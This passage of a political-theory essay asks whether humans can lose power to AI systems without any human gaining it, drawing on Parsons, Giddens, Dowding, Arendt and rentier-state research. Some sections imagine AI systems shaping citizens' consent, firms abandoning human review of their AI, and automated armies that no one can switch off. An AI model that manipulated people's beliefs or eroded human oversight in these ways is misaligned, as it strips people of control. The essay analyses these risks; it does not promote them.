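The East German example shows that people can benefit when their institutions become weaker. The state had been good at watching its citizens and stopping them from leaving, and when it could no longer do this, they could do things it had prevented for decades. People in the country with the charter might face a similar choice. If they could shut down some of the AI-run institutions and run cruder ones themselves, the country would achieve less but they would decide more of what it did.

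The table shows amounts of power, not shares. If the total rose from 100 to 1,000 while the human part rose from 100 to 200, people would be able to do twice as much as before, but their share would have fallen from 100% to 20%. A realist who measures power by relative position would call this a loss.

The human part can also hide large differences between people. Read wants a theory of power to explain what individuals, households and classes gain or lose, but he does not require that everyone gain. Such a requirement would rule out almost any reform. The abolition of slavery, for example, reduced the power of slave owners. If a small group could secretly amend the charter, that group would be a human winner.

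### Does it matter whether people consent?

Parsons could reply that the country with the charter is not powerful at all, because his definition of power requires legitimate obligations and publicly accepted goals. If people follow the charter only because they have no choice, the country has lost power in his sense, and total power has fallen along with the power humans hold.

This reply works if people resent the charter, but less well if they support it because AI systems have taught them to. Suppose AI systems run the schools, choose the news and answer most people's questions about politics, and every ten years 95% of citizens vote to keep the charter. Their vote may only be an example of Lukes's third face of power, the shaping of what people want, even though it looks like a very strong public commitment. The leaders Mills described manipulated consent on purpose. Here, nobody need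 have intended it, since the systems might have learned which lessons and news stories keep people content.

Still, we cannot dismiss people's consent just because something has shaped it. Parents, teachers and newspapers shape everybody's opinions, and if that were enough to invalidate consent, no government could be legitimate. The social theorist Mark Haugaard defines authority as a belief in legitimacy, and thinks both democratic and authoritarian governments rest on it, while kleptocracies rely mainly on coercion. Democracy and authoritarianism differ in how people come to hold the belief.

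Parsons's defenders therefore have to decide what "legitimate" means. If the charter is legitimate as long as people believe it is, the AI-run country is powerful. If people must also have come to that belief fairly, the country may not count as powerful. But then a sociologist would have to judge whether people's consent was fairly obtained before saying whether their society had any power.

The first meaning seems more useful. *The Four Dimensions of Power* (Haugaard, 2020) recommends describing how power works before judging whether it is good, while accepting that nobody can separate the two completely. A sociologist who followed this advice could say that the AI-run country has a great deal of power and its people very little. This tells us more than saying the country has no power because its citizens' consent is defective. It also means that requiring legitimacy does not answer Read's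 criticism of Parsons.

### Whether the losers can win next time

Haugaard also judges a political order in a way that depends less on what people currently believe. In *Democracy, Political Power, and Authority* (Haugaard, 2010), he considers why losing an election is different from being conquered. According to Read, Haugaard's answer is that the loser of an undemocratic struggle may "remain subaltern for good", whereas the loser of an election may win the next one. Both sides therefore have a reason to preserve the rules. Haugaard concludes that democracy increases the total amount of power and is positive-sum for the system as a whole, but only if its principles, including equality and impartiality, allow for what he calls repeat play.

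The political scientist Adam Przeworski, whose argument appears in Good Authority's *Why do election losers accept their losses*, also thinks the next election matters. He argues that losers accept a result out of self-interest, when they expect to be better off living with it than challenging it. It helps that they know when the next election will be but not who will win it.

Haugaard's claim makes sense only if power includes more than holding office, because the total time in office is fixed. Over ten terms, two parties that take turns hold office for five terms each, while a dictator who never leaves holds it for all ten. Power plausibly does include more. An elected government can usually count on its opponents to pay their taxes and obey its laws, so it can spend its term building railways instead of fighting its opponents. Meanwhile, they can publish newspapers, run cities and prepare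 for the next campaign. The winner of a civil war may not be able to count on taxes or obedience from a hostile population, and the losers may not be able to organise at all.

Read adds that the losers must have a real chance of winning, not only the right to vote and nominate candidates. Suppose a linguistic minority makes up a fifth of the electorate and loses every vote on the language of its schools for a hundred years. Its members can vote as freely as anyone else, but on this issue elections do not give them the prospect of future power that Haugaard's argument requires.

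In the country with the charter, the whole electorate is in that minority's position. Two human parties might still take turns in office, and each loser might have an excellent chance of winning next time, but they would be competing for offices that no longer affect the charter. To apply Haugaard's criterion properly, we have to look at disagreements between people and the AI-run institutions. If citizens can never prevail when most of them want one thing and the institutions pursue another, they have lost for good, however fair the elections are.

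Haugaard's criterion therefore leads to a different conclusion from Parsons's concept. The AI-run country might achieve more every year, but its power would not be positive-sum in the sense Haugaard considers desirable. In the 2020 book, he requires such power to respect everyone involved as an end in themselves. He also thinks that domination usually depends on giving people something they want, as when exploited employees stay in a job because they need the wage. Citizens might similarly put up with the charter because it keeps them healthy and rich.

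The criterion also works better when the system has shaped people's consent. It depends on what people could do if they changed their minds, so the 95% vote for the charter is not enough to show whether it is met. But if almost nobody ever changes their mind, it may be hard to find out what would happen if they did. Peace is not good evidence either, because people may accept a defeat when they expect another chance or when they think resistance is hopeless, and they may behave much the same in both cases.

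A permanent loss on a single matter need not mean disempowerment. A country that abolishes slavery may intend that slave owners never win on that issue again, but they can still vote on taxes and schools. People might also decide that AI systems should permanently prevent anyone from making smallpox. Everyone would lose one option, and most people would probably be freer to pursue the others. The charter is different because it covers most of what the country does and people can no longer decide which of their decisions should be permanent.

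## Losing power when nobody takes it

People who cannot get what they want often conclude that somebody is stopping them. The political scientist Keith Dowding, in *Rational Choice and Political Power* (1991), called this inference the "blame fallacy". *Power and Luck* (Lukes and Haglund, 2005) quotes him describing it as the belief that "the powerlessness of people entails that there are other powerful people stopping them". Some powerless people do have a powerful opponent, but their powerlessness alone does not show that they have one.

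Dowding's reason is that groups differ in how well they can organise, and that some of the difference comes from the groups themselves. Large groups have particular trouble, as the economist Mancur Olson explained in 1965. Suppose 100,000 residents of a town would each gain $100 from cleaner air, and joining the campaign for it would take time worth $20 to each of them. The campaign would be well worth it for the town as a whole. But if one more campaigner raises its chance of success by only one in 10,000, that person's expected gain from joining is one cent. Residents who consider only their own gains and losses therefore stay at home, and the air stays dirty even though nobody has silenced them.

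Dowding applied this to Gary, Indiana, a steel town that was slow to pass a law against air pollution. Lukes had used the case as evidence of the power of U.S. Steel, which seemed to keep the issue off the agenda while doing very little. Dowding thought the company was mostly lucky that its opponents could not organise. In his account, nearby East Chicago acted earlier largely because an official in the public attorney's office took up the issue. In *Rational choice and community power structures*, Dowding, Dunleavy and colleagues argue more generally that both the pluralists and their radical critics misread power because they ignored problems of collective action.

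Dowding calls an advantage like the company's "systematic luck". Its holders predictably get what they want without acting, because of how their society works. He suggests that powerful people, unlike merely lucky ones, can respond when someone challenges their interests. By this test, shareholders could benefit from everyone else's weakness for decades without gaining any power. If AI-run firms then stopped paying dividends and the shareholders could do nothing about it, this would show that they had only been lucky.

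Lukes and Haglund object that collective action problems have a history in which powerful people often played a part. In the American South, racist attitudes kept white strikers from joining black workers against the mining companies. Weak labour laws let American companies make it hard to form a union. The powerful need not have planned such obstacles, since investors can put people out of work without ever having heard of them. Lukes and Haglund also doubt that "systematic luck" explains anything, because an advantage that recurs for decades must have a cause, which the word "luck" does not identify.

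This is a good reason to keep investigating after finding that a group failed to organise. But it does not justify the inference Dowding rejected, and Lukes and Haglund agree that one has to show that power is at work rather than assume it. Even someone who causes others to lose power may not gain any from it. For example, an investor who closes a factory may lose money too.

### Morriss on ability, Arendt on acting together

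The philosopher Peter Morriss gives a more general reason why a loss of power need not have a winner. In *Power: A Philosophical Analysis* (1987), he treats power as an ability, and one person can lose an ability without anyone else gaining it. If a surgeon's hands begin to shake, she can no longer operate, and no other surgeon gets any better at it. Morriss writes, in a passage that Read quotes, that "Power, itself, is never constant-sum," but he accepts that one person can sometimes gain power only when another loses it. Competition can have this effect even though abilities have no fixed total. Two surgeons may both improve, but if they apply for the same post, whatever raises one's chance of getting it lowers the other's.

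Morriss keeps the phrase "power over" for cases in which someone's main aim is to "kick others around", and this narrow use is part of why Read thinks he rejects the fixed total too easily. A cotton planter may have had no wish to kick his slaves around, and he was not competing with them for a prize, but his ability to produce a cheap crop depended on their inability to leave. Morriss is right that not every ability depends on someone else's inability. Finding out how often one does requires studying the relations between people that his definition leaves in the background.

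The political philosopher Hannah Arendt located power in those relations. In *The Human Condition* (1958), she wrote that power arises among people who act together and "vanishes the moment they disperse". It belongs to the group and never to one member. The Hannah Arendt Center's *When Power is Lost* contrasts power with weapons and food, which people can store for emergencies. If Arendt is right, a group's power can disappear without passing to anyone, because no member can keep it when the group breaks up and no outsider can seize it.

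Markell (2011) points out in *Power, Arrest, Dispersal* that for Arendt, power vanishes when people disperse, not as soon as they stop acting. So a group could presumably keep its power through a pause, as long as its members stayed together.

Poland in the early 1980s shows both the attraction of Arendt's account and its main weakness. In 1981 the independent trade union Solidarity had nearly ten million members, who could do together what none of them could have done alone. That December the government declared martial law, arrested the union's leaders and banned strikes. On Arendt's account, the members' power vanished when soldiers dispersed them, and the government did not acquire it, because she considered violence the opposite of power. But early in 1982 the government raised food prices steeply, although much smaller increases in 1980 had set off a wave of strikes. The government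 had plainly regained an ability that the union had taken from it.

Read makes this criticism in general terms. He agrees with Arendt that power differs from violence, but thinks her strict opposition between them leaves out much of what people ordinarily mean by power. He also thinks she cannot keep to it herself, as when she calls the secret police the "power basis" of a totalitarian ruler. He compares her concept to an on-off switch. In her terms, a group either has power or does not, so she cannot describe people who can still act together but achieve only half of what they used to.

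### Two firms that stop checking their AI

An invented example can illustrate Dowding's point about coordination together with a measurable loss. Two rival insurers, Alder and Birch, use AI systems to set prices and decide claims, and people at each firm review the decisions. A unit is a fixed amount of what a firm's people can bring about or prevent. While both firms keep human review, each controls 5 units.

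Dropping review has two effects:

- The firm loses 2 units, because its people no longer understand the system's decisions well enough to direct it.
- It becomes cheaper and faster, and so takes business worth 3 units from a rival that still reviews.

If both firms drop review, neither has an advantage and each loses 2 units. The table gives Alder's control first and Birch's second.

| | Birch keeps review | Birch drops review |
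|---|---|---|
| Alder keeps review | 5, 5 | 2, 6 |
| Alder drops review | 6, 2 | 3, 3 |

Alder does better by dropping review whatever Birch does. It gets 6 units instead of 5 if Birch keeps review, and 3 instead of 2 if Birch drops it. The same is true of Birch. When both firms drop review, the total falls from 10 to 6, and neither has won. Game theorists call this a prisoner's dilemma.

More generally, write $t$ for the control that one firm can take from the other and $\ell$ for the control it gives up by dropping review. Dropping review changes a firm's own control by

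$$t-\ell,$$

whatever its rival does, so each firm drops review if $t$ is larger than $\ell$. But when both have done so, each has lost $\ell$ and gained nothing. The struggle over $t$ is constant-sum, but it is also the reason why both firms give up $\ell$, which neither of them gets. A contest over a fixed amount can therefore make the total shrink. Someone who followed Riker's advice and looked only at who beat whom would record a draw.

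Each board might blame the other, and with some justice, because each would have kept more control if its rival had not dropped review. They would still commit a version of the blame fallacy if they concluded that the rival must be better off. (With two boards that could foresee the result, Mills would probably not call this drift, though he might if there were two thousand.)

Lukes and Haglund would ask how the firms got into this position. Suppose both bought their AI systems from the same supplier, which made review slow and expensive so that customers would buy its automatic version. The supplier might then have gained power as the insurers lost it. The insurers' customers might have gained something too, if cheaper insurance let them start businesses that would otherwise have been too risky. The example assumes that no other person gained anything, and it leaves aside whether the AI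 systems did. It shows that people can lose power through ordinary competition without any other person gaining it, but not how often this happens. Real competition among AI developers is also much more complicated.

### Lost power and unused power

The strongest objection to the example is that the two boards could meet next week and agree to restore review, and each firm would then control 5 units again. If so, the firms never lost power and have only failed to use it, much as a man who leaves his car in the garage has not lost the ability to drive.

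Morriss distinguished between having an ability and being in a position to exercise it, which he called "ableness". A pianist in a house without a piano has the ability to play but not the ableness. Pansardi (2012), in *Power to and power over*, explains that ability covers everything people could bring about if certain conditions held, while ableness covers only what they can bring about in their actual conditions. Pansardi thinks power is ableness and would drop the extra word. Dowding (2008), in *Power, Capability and Ableness*, calls the distinction important and argues that strategy belongs in the concept of power, because what someone can achieve depends partly on how other people will respond.

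Each insurer can restore its own review at any time, but if it does so alone, its control falls from 3 units to 2. Each gets back to 5 only if both do. Recovery therefore depends on whether they can make a lasting agreement, because each would still gain a unit by secretly breaking it.

If they had to deal with each other only once, the agreement would probably fail. But rival firms usually compete for years. Suppose Alder breaks the agreement, and Birch finds out within a year and drops review for good. Alder gains 1 unit in the first year and loses 2 in every year after that. Let $\delta$ be the value Alder places on a unit of control next year compared with one this year, so that $\delta = 0.5$ means it cares half as much. Keeping the agreement is at least as good as breaking it if

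$$1 \le 2\delta + 2\delta^2 + 2\delta^3 + \dots = \frac{2\delta}{1-\delta},$$

which is true whenever $\delta$ is at least one third. So even quite impatient firms could keep their promise without a court to enforce it, provided that each could soon tell when the other had broken it.

The objection succeeds for two such firms. They still employ their reviewers and an agreement would hold, so they have power that they are not using. They might be careless, but calling them disempowered would be misleading. But unused power can be lost in several ways.

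The skills needed to check an AI system may disappear. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy distinguishes understanding French from being able to learn it in classes, and from being awake and so able to understand it now. An insurer whose reviewers are on holiday is like a French speaker who is asleep. If the reviewers retired fifteen years ago and nobody replaced them, the insurer is more like someone who has never taken a class. It may be able to train new reviewers, but until it does, it has lost the ability to check its system. Training will be harder if the only remaining source of expertise on insurance claims is the system that needs checking.

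Agreement may also become impossible. Two directors who dislike each other could make a deal but choose not to, so their power is unused. Two thousand insurers in forty countries may all want to restore review but be unable to, because none of them can see whether the others are keeping their word. They would succeed if they all tried, but so would almost any group, including the residents of Gary. It seems more useful to ask whether some of them could take a step that would bring in the rest, such as founding an inspectorate or persuading a legislature to require review. In East Chicago one official was enough, so the residents' power over their air had been unused rather than lost.

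Arendt's account is stricter, because it holds that a dispersed group has no power, whatever it could do if it met again. That seems too strict for Solidarity, which survived underground and in 1989 won nearly every parliamentary seat it could contest. Habermas, in *Hannah Arendt's Communications Concept of Power*, describes her concept as the ability to agree freely on a common course of action. This version suits the insurers better, since they could keep that ability between meetings and would lose it only when they could no longer reach an agreement.

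Finally, taking power back may require more than the firms have. Suppose restoring review would use up 6 units at each firm in the first year. The agreement is worth 2 units a year to each firm, so both would recover the 6 units in three years. But each firm controls only 3 units, so neither can restore review unless someone lends it the other 3, even though they have an agreement and know how to do the work.

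Using a power can require more or less sacrifice, so no exact point separates unused power from lost power. A government might be able to switch off the AI systems that run its electricity grid, but only by leaving hospitals without electricity for a month. It would still seem to have some power over the grid, but less than a government that could switch to human operators within an hour. If it could not survive the month, or if it would control even less afterwards than it did before, it has lost that power for practical purposes.

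Unused power can become lost power without another decision. Reviewers retire and other businesses come to depend on faster claims, so each year the insurers put off an agreement makes the next attempt harder. The boards may not notice, because they behave the same way whether or not they could still restore review. They could find out by restoring it for a week every year, as a hospital tests its emergency generator. If the test failed, they might not know how long ago they had lost the ability.

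## Giddens on the leverage of subordinates when their labour is not needed

Most people's influence over large institutions comes from what those institutions need from them, such as work, taxes and obedience. The British sociologist Anthony Giddens put this dependence at the centre of his account of power. He thought that superiors depend to some extent on their subordinates, so even very weak people usually have something to withhold. AI might remove this leverage by producing a ruler who does not need subordinates.

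### What Giddens accepted from Parsons

Giddens began with a critique of Parsons, *'Power' in the Recent Writings of Talcott Parsons* (1968). He accepted that power can expand, since a government and its citizens can both gain abilities that neither had before, but he objected to how Parsons allowed for this. Parsons defined power as the capacity to get people to meet legitimate obligations, so he had little to say about rulers who use their position to benefit one group.

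Suppose landowners control a country's parliament and make the peasants give up a tenth of each harvest to pay for roads. The roads run only between the landowners' estates, but the peasants pay because they have learned in church that obedience is their duty. Parsons could correctly say that the country has gained the power to build roads, but his definition gives him no reason to ask whom the roads serve or who arranged for the church to teach obedience.

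Parsons meant his treatment of power to replace "coercion theory", which explains social order by force and conflicting interests. Giddens concluded that Parsons's treatment was at least as partisan, and that it set aside or ignored most of the points in dispute. He also thought Parsons and the conflict theorist Ralf Dahrendorf were wrong to imply that the main question was whether shared values hold a society together. In his view, the two sides really differed over how people come to share values and what keeps them in agreement.

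Mills had made a similar complaint about manipulated consent. But Giddens also wanted to keep Parsons's point that power can grow, so he needed a concept that covered both cooperation and domination.

### A broad and a narrow sense

Giddens developed two senses of power in books published in 1976 and 1979. In the broad sense, power is the capacity to "make a difference" to what happens (*The Constitution of Society*, 1984). In the narrow sense, it is the capacity to secure outcomes that depend on what other people do. A woman who digs her own well has power in the broad sense, while a village head who gets her neighbours to dig one also has power in the narrow sense, because getting that well depended on their work.

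The broad sense applies even when people do not get what they intended or have no good options. Giddens gives the example of a submarine officer who means to change course but pulls the wrong lever and sinks the *Bismarck*. The officer sank the ship even though he did not intend to. Similarly, someone who "has no choice" but to take a badly paid job still acts when she takes it, whereas someone who blinks at a sudden movement only reacts.

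Neither sense requires a conflict. Giddens accepted Bachrach and Baratz's two faces of power and rejected the third that Lukes had added, but he complained that Bachrach and Baratz still treated power as zero-sum. In *Structuration Theory, Empirical Research and Social Critique*, an extract from the 1984 book, he calls it a mistake to treat power as inherently divisive. He describes power struggles as attempts to divide up the resources that give people control over others' circumstances. Two brothers may fight over who inherits a mill, even though the mill lets their whole village make bread.

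Dickie-Clark (1984), in *Anthony Giddens's Theory of Structuration*, thinks this scheme successfully combines Parsons's view of power as a facility with the "over-simple, but useful" view of it as a zero-sum game. Giddens's definition leaves open which view fits a given case, but he had not shown how often each one does.

### The dialectic of control

Giddens thought that lasting power relations make people depend on one another, though seldom equally. The weaker side can use the stronger side's dependence to influence how the stronger side acts. He called this the *dialectic of control*. Browne (2016), in *The Dialectic of Control*, traces the idea to Hegel's account of lordship and bondage, which is often considered the main influence on Marx's view of class conflict. Marx's capitalists own the factories but rely on wage labourers to run them.

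Giddens wrote in the 1979 book that "the most dependent actor or party in a relationship retains some autonomy", as quoted in the blog post *Power and Agency* (2012). The post infers that both sides may gain power, both may lose it, or one may gain while the other loses. This is compatible with Giddens's view but does not follow from mutual dependence alone, because two people could depend on each other and still only be able to divide a fixed sum.

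Giddens also held that a person who loses all capacity to make a difference ceases to be an agent. Such a person may still think and feel but can no longer intervene in what happens, even by refusing. Dickie-Clark gives someone in a strait-jacket as a possible example. Anyone less confined has some autonomy, even if suicide is the only way left to use it.

Giddens's account fits strikes most easily. Workers with no seat on the board can still stop production, and fear of a stoppage affects what the owners offer them. But the workers' leverage depends on how hard they are to replace. In August 1981, more than 11,000 American air traffic controllers stayed on strike after President Reagan ordered them back to work. Reagan dismissed them, but supervisors, military controllers and non-striking staff kept a large part of the country's flights going. The strike failed completely, although the controllers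 had seemed nearly indispensable.

Prison guards have keys, weapons and legal authority, but there are few of them and they want a quiet day. The sociologist Gresham Sykes, who studied a maximum-security prison in New Jersey in the 1950s, found that guards overlooked minor offences in return for general good behaviour. A guard whose block was always in uproar looked incompetent to his superiors, so the inmates could make trouble for him without attacking him.

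Prisons may still be a poor guide to the rest of society. Green (2015) notes in *Transcending the Carceral Archipelago* that Giddens made this objection to the French philosopher Michel Foucault, who had used the prison as a model of modern power. Giddens thought closed institutions like prisons were the exception. Most people can go home after work, meet others and look for a different employer, so they have more ways to resist than Foucault's prisoners.

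Even prisoners can get leverage from people outside. The British government did not need the labour of the Irish republican prisoners who went on hunger strike in 1981, ten of whom died. Their protest had political force because voters in Ireland, and governments elsewhere, cared whether they lived. One of them, Bobby Sands, won a seat in Parliament during the strike. Soon after the strike ended, the government granted some of the prisoners' demands, including the right to wear their own clothes.

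Slavery is a harder case. American slave owners depended on their slaves for almost everything they sold, and slaves used this dependence by working slowly, breaking tools or hiding for a few days at harvest time. Some got a lighter workload or kept a family together. But these methods did not end slavery, and an owner who felt threatened could whip or sell the people he depended on. Slaves had far more leverage during the Civil War, when hundreds of thousands escaped to the Union army's lines. This took labour from the Confederacy, and many of the men then fought against it.

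Read thinks very unequal relations are unlikely to make both sides more powerful. The history of slavery supports him, since masters and slaves depended on each other for more than two centuries without sharing power in any important sense.

### Does leverage that always exists explain anything?

If slaves, prisoners and company directors all have some leverage, we learn very little from knowing that someone has it. Leverage alone does not explain why a director can leave with a pension while a slave cannot leave at all. Saying that everyone has leverage may also make domination sound milder than it is. A man whose only possible act of resistance is to kill himself has some autonomy in Giddens's sense, but he might be insulted to hear this called a share of control.

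Giddens could answer that subordinates always have some leverage, but the amount varies. He says subordinates in different situations differ "very substantially" in what they can do with their resources. This is a good reply, but it means most of the explanation must come from whatever makes the amount vary. For a strike, we can roughly calculate the amount.

Suppose a firm loses £100,000, net of saved wages, for each day that production stops completely. Its workers can afford to strike for 20 days. They want a pay rise that would cost the firm £2,000 a day for the 500 days of the next contract, or £1 million. A 20-day strike that stopped all production would cost the firm £2 million, so it would do better to agree.

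Now suppose machines can maintain 60% of production during a strike. A strike would then cost the firm £800,000, which is less than the rise, so the firm lets the workers strike. They still do 40% of the work, but they can no longer win the rise.

More generally, let $d$ be the share of production that stops, $V$ the daily loss when everything stops, $T$ the number of days the workers can hold out and $L$ the number of days the new contract lasts. If the firm considers only these costs, the largest daily pay rise it will accept to avoid the strike is

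$$x_{\max}=\frac{dVT}{L}.$$

With the figures above, this is £4,000 a day when the strike stops everything, £1,600 when it stops 40%, and nothing when it stops none. Workers with savings can increase $T$. If workers cannot agree to strike together, $d$ falls, even if their jobs are essential. A union may therefore lose the ability to win a large demand well before its members become unnecessary, though it could still win a smaller one.

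The formula leaves out friendship, law and public opinion, any of which might lead an employer to pay more. Still, it shows that leverage from labour can shrink to zero. Giddens expected subordinates always to keep some leverage, but any they have left at that point must come from something other than their work.

### A ruler who needs nobody

A ruler whose farms, factories, police and army consisted of AI systems that carried out his orders would not need people to grow his food, pay for his army or arrest his opponents. Kulveit and colleagues fear that states will move in this direction, though in their scenario the ruler may lose control too.

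This could happen without anyone planning it. Giddens describes a model of housing segregation in which coins on a chessboard represent members of two groups. Each coin moves until at least half of its neighbours belong to its group. The coins end up extremely segregated, although nobody in either group wanted that, and Giddens calls the result "everyone's doing and no one's". Similarly, if firms and ministries each automated for their own reasons, the ruler could end up with nobody he had to bargain with.

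Strikes lose their force first, because people who don't work in the ruler's factories can't stop work there. Consumer boycotts would lose force too, although people sometimes argue that firms would still need customers. A firm needs customers because their money pays for the labour and materials it uses. A ruler whose machines mine the ore, make the goods and repair one another can produce what he wants without selling anything to the public, so he has no use for customers with nothing to offer in exchange.

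Tax refusal fails for a similar reason. The ruler's income comes from the machines, so his citizens cannot threaten to cut it off. They may live on an allowance he pays them, which he can threaten to stop.

Desertion has brought down many governments. In Manila in February 1986, crowds blocked the marines' armoured vehicles on a main road, and the marines would not drive through them. Ferdinand Marcos, who had ruled the Philippines for twenty years, fled within days. An automated army has no relatives in the crowd, and it could disobey an order only if somebody had designed it to do so or if it malfunctioned. In this example, the ruler's army obeys him.

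Votes do not depend on voters' labour in the same direct way. An election transfers power when officials, police and soldiers start taking orders from the winner. If the machines obey the ruler personally, he can lose by 90% to 10% and stay in power. If they obey whoever wins the election, the result might be more secure than it is today, since no general could ignore it. Votes could still decide who rules in a country that needs nobody's work. But the ruler would have a strong reason to change the machines' instructions before he lost, and fewer people would be in a position to refuse to help him.

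Some influence does not depend on usefulness. A baby does no work, yet its parents get up at night when it cries. The ruler might likewise feed everyone because he is kind or because he enjoys popularity. In Giddens's terms, a ruler who wants his people's approval still depends on them for something they can withhold. This leverage is fragile, because he may be satisfied with the approval of a few hundred courtiers, and his successor may not want any.

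The citizens could also try to obstruct him by cutting cables or occupying buildings. An automated police force makes this harder, but not necessarily impossible. Repairs would use up some of his resources, so he would have a reason to make concessions if they took less.

The citizens can remain agents. They can marry, plant gardens and write books, so they still make a difference in the broad sense. But they can no longer make much difference to the ruler, who could also take away much of what they can still do if he chose to.

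### What oil revenue does to citizens' leverage

No state has yet managed without human labour, but some have needed very little of their citizens' money. Political scientists call these rentier states because they get their income from rents on a resource such as oil rather than from taxes on what people earn. If governments listen to people because they need their taxes, rentier states should be less democratic than others.

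Michael Ross (2001), in *Does Oil Hinder Democracy?*, tested this with data on 113 countries from 1971 to 1997. He compared oil exports with how democratic each country was, allowing for income and several other factors. Countries that relied more on oil exports tended to be more authoritarian, even outside the Middle East. Other mineral exports showed a similar pattern, but farm exports did not. Ross found some support for three explanations. Oil governments can keep taxes low and spend generously, they can afford larger security forces, and oil wealth may not draw people into the industrial and service jobs in which they learn to organise.

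The evidence is mixed. Michael Herb (2005), in *No Representation without Taxation?*, measured rents as a share of government revenue, which is closer to the idea behind the theory. He did not find consistent support for the theory.

Stephen Haber and Victor Menaldo (2011) raised a different problem in *Do Natural Resources Fuel Authoritarianism?*. An oil state may be undemocratic for reasons unrelated to oil. Saudi Arabia, for example, was already an absolute monarchy when prospectors found oil there in 1938. Haber and Menaldo therefore compared each country with itself over time, using data going back to 1800. Countries did not generally become more authoritarian as they came to rely more on oil and minerals, and in some of the tests they became more democratic.

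Jørgen Juel Andersen and Ross (2014) replied in *The Big Oil Change* that such a long period mixes two very different oil industries. Before the 1970s, foreign companies controlled most of the oil and kept much of the profit. Governments then nationalised the oil and received far more of the money. Reanalysing Haber and Menaldo's data, Andersen and Ross found that oil wealth did make transitions to democracy less likely, but only after these changes.

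This is a reasonable explanation for the conflicting results, because the theory concerns money that rulers receive, and they received relatively little for most of the long period. But it rests on a shorter stretch of history, in which many other things changed. The evidence moderately supports the claim that oil revenue helps existing autocrats stay in power, but gives much weaker support to the claim that it would turn a well-established democracy into a dictatorship.

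### The intelligence curse

*The Intelligence Curse*, a series of essays by Luke Drago and Rudolf Laine (2025), applies the idea of a resource curse to AI. Like Kulveit and colleagues, Drago and Laine start from institutions' need for people's work. They argue that once AI does that work, the powerful will get a better return from AI systems and lose their incentive to invest in anyone else. They expect firms to stop hiring junior staff, then automate increasingly senior jobs. They want to prevent this by making AI safer without centralising control of it, spreading AI that helps people do things themselves, and strengthening democratic institutions.

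Their argument is that people will lose political influence and that the powerful will neglect them. The studies of oil and democracy bear mainly on the first claim. One of Ross's explanations is that oil states spend money on their citizens to keep them quiet, which is the opposite of neglect. In early 2011, as uprisings spread through the Arab world, Saudi Arabia's King Abdullah announced about $130 billion of spending, much of it on housing, jobs and wages. Ordinary Saudis had few votes that mattered, but the king plainly cared whether they rebelled.

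An automated police force could remove that reason for generosity. In this respect, the danger is greater than the example of oil states suggests, because oil replaces taxpayers but not soldiers, nurses or the people who produce the oil. The Shah of Iran got most of his revenue from oil, so he needed little money from most Iranians, but he still depended on the oil workers. In the autumn of 1978, a strike by about 37,000 of them, roughly one Iranian in a thousand, cut production from about six million barrels a day to about one and a half million. Exports had stopped by the end of December, and the Shah left the country in January.

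Oil states also depend on foreigners to buy their oil, and a small state may need an ally to defend it, as Kuwait did when Iraq invaded in 1990. But depending on foreigners can help a ruler against his own people. Bahrain recruited many of its police from abroad and called in Saudi troops during the protests of 2011. A self-sufficient AI economy would not need foreign buyers or foreign police.

In other ways, the comparison may be too pessimistic. AI could make a country so rich that providing everyone with a comfortable income would cost its rulers very little, although that income alone would not give people power. Many of the countries that develop AI are also already democracies. Norway had long been a democracy when it found its large oil reserves in 1969, and it put much of the revenue into a public fund and kept holding free elections. But Norwegians also kept working and paying high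 taxes, so their government still needed them. Norway shows that a democracy can keep control of a valuable resource, but not whether it could do so if its citizens' work had lost its value.

Kuwait is a less reassuring case. Oil paid for most of its government, but its elected assembly could still question ministers and force them out. In May 2024, the emir dissolved the assembly and suspended parts of the constitution for up to four years. One case cannot show that oil caused the dissolution, especially since the assembly had survived decades of oil wealth. But it shows how much the assembly depended on the emir's willingness to tolerate it.

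Oil also differs from AI because it cannot make decisions. However little a ruling family needs its citizens, people still decide how to spend the oil money. The evidence from rentier states can therefore support the claim that power will become concentrated among a few people, but not the claim that all humans will lose it. Drago and Laine mainly worry about a future in which powerful people stop needing everyone else, and those people would be human winners.

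### Does the ruler gain?

In Giddens's broad sense, the ruler who needs nobody has gained a great deal of power. He can move a river or build a city without persuading anyone, and nobody can make him bargain. His citizens have lost much of their ability to affect what happens in their country. The ruler is a human winner, so the example does not yet show that humans can lose power without one.

The result is stranger in the narrow sense, because the ruler and his citizens both appear to lose power and neither gains any. A pharaoh who wanted a tomb had to get thousands of people to build it, so his ability to obtain one was power in the narrow sense. If machines build the tomb, he no longer depends on other people for it, and his ability to obtain it is no longer narrow power. The same is true of his food, roads and defence. His citizens lose narrow power too, because they can no longer use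 his dependence to get things from him.

This would be a poor reason to say that nobody won. A woman who buys a car no longer needs a taxi driver to get her to the station, so she secures one fewer outcome through someone else, but she still gets there, and more easily. The ruler has lost narrow power in the same harmless way, because he stopped needing people rather than because they stopped obeying him.

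The ruler may even have more control over people than before. Some outcomes consist of what people do, so they will always depend on people. If he wants everyone to bow when he passes, machines cannot bow for them, but automated police can punish anyone who doesn't. His narrow power then covers fewer outcomes but is greater over those that remain.

Dowding draws a similar distinction that gives a clearer answer. Lukes and Haglund quote his definitions of "outcome power" as the ability to bring about outcomes, and of "social power" as the ability to do so by deliberately changing other actors' incentives. The ruler has gained both, since he can reward or punish anyone whether or not he needs them. Dowding also says that people are socially powerful because of the resources they bring to a bargain, and the ruler's citizens now bring very little.

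Other people might gain power on the way to this position. As the Iranian strike shows, when a ruler needs fewer people, those he still needs may have more leverage. A ruler whose army runs on software might depend on forty engineers, any ten of whom could disable it. They would have more leverage than the air traffic controllers had in 1981, as long as nobody else could do their work. Rulers have reason to fear such people. An emperor with automated guards could have dismissed Rome's Praetorian Guard, whose members were supposed to protect emperors but killed several of them, and in 193 auctioned the throne to the highest bidder.

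He would then depend on the automated guards. This dependence would be a minor inconvenience, like a modern government's dependence on its telephones, if he could switch the guards off, replace them or overrule them. If he could do none of these things, he would no longer be a winner in the broad sense, whatever his title. His orders might still produce results for years, but only because the systems happened to keep following them.

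Human guards are dangerous, but an emperor can raise their pay, promote a rival commander or threaten their families, because they depend on him as he depends on them. A ruler may have no such hold over machines that get their electricity and spare parts from other machines. His weakness does not depend on whether an AI system could itself count as the stronger party in the relationship, since a person can depend completely on something that wants nothing from him, as a patient depends on a ventilator.

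If neither the ruler nor any engineer or rival can control the machines, then he and his citizens have all lost power with no human winner. He would be in the position he had put his citizens in, perhaps well fed but with nothing useful to withhold.

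## Luhmann on power in a society without a centre

The German sociologist Niklas Luhmann (1927–1998) argued that nobody can own power, that its total is not fixed, and that no person, class or government directs a modern society as a whole. If he was right, humanity cannot lose its power over society because it never had any, and there is no point in looking for whoever took it. People could still lose a great deal, but one would have to describe the loss differently.

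### Six assumptions about power

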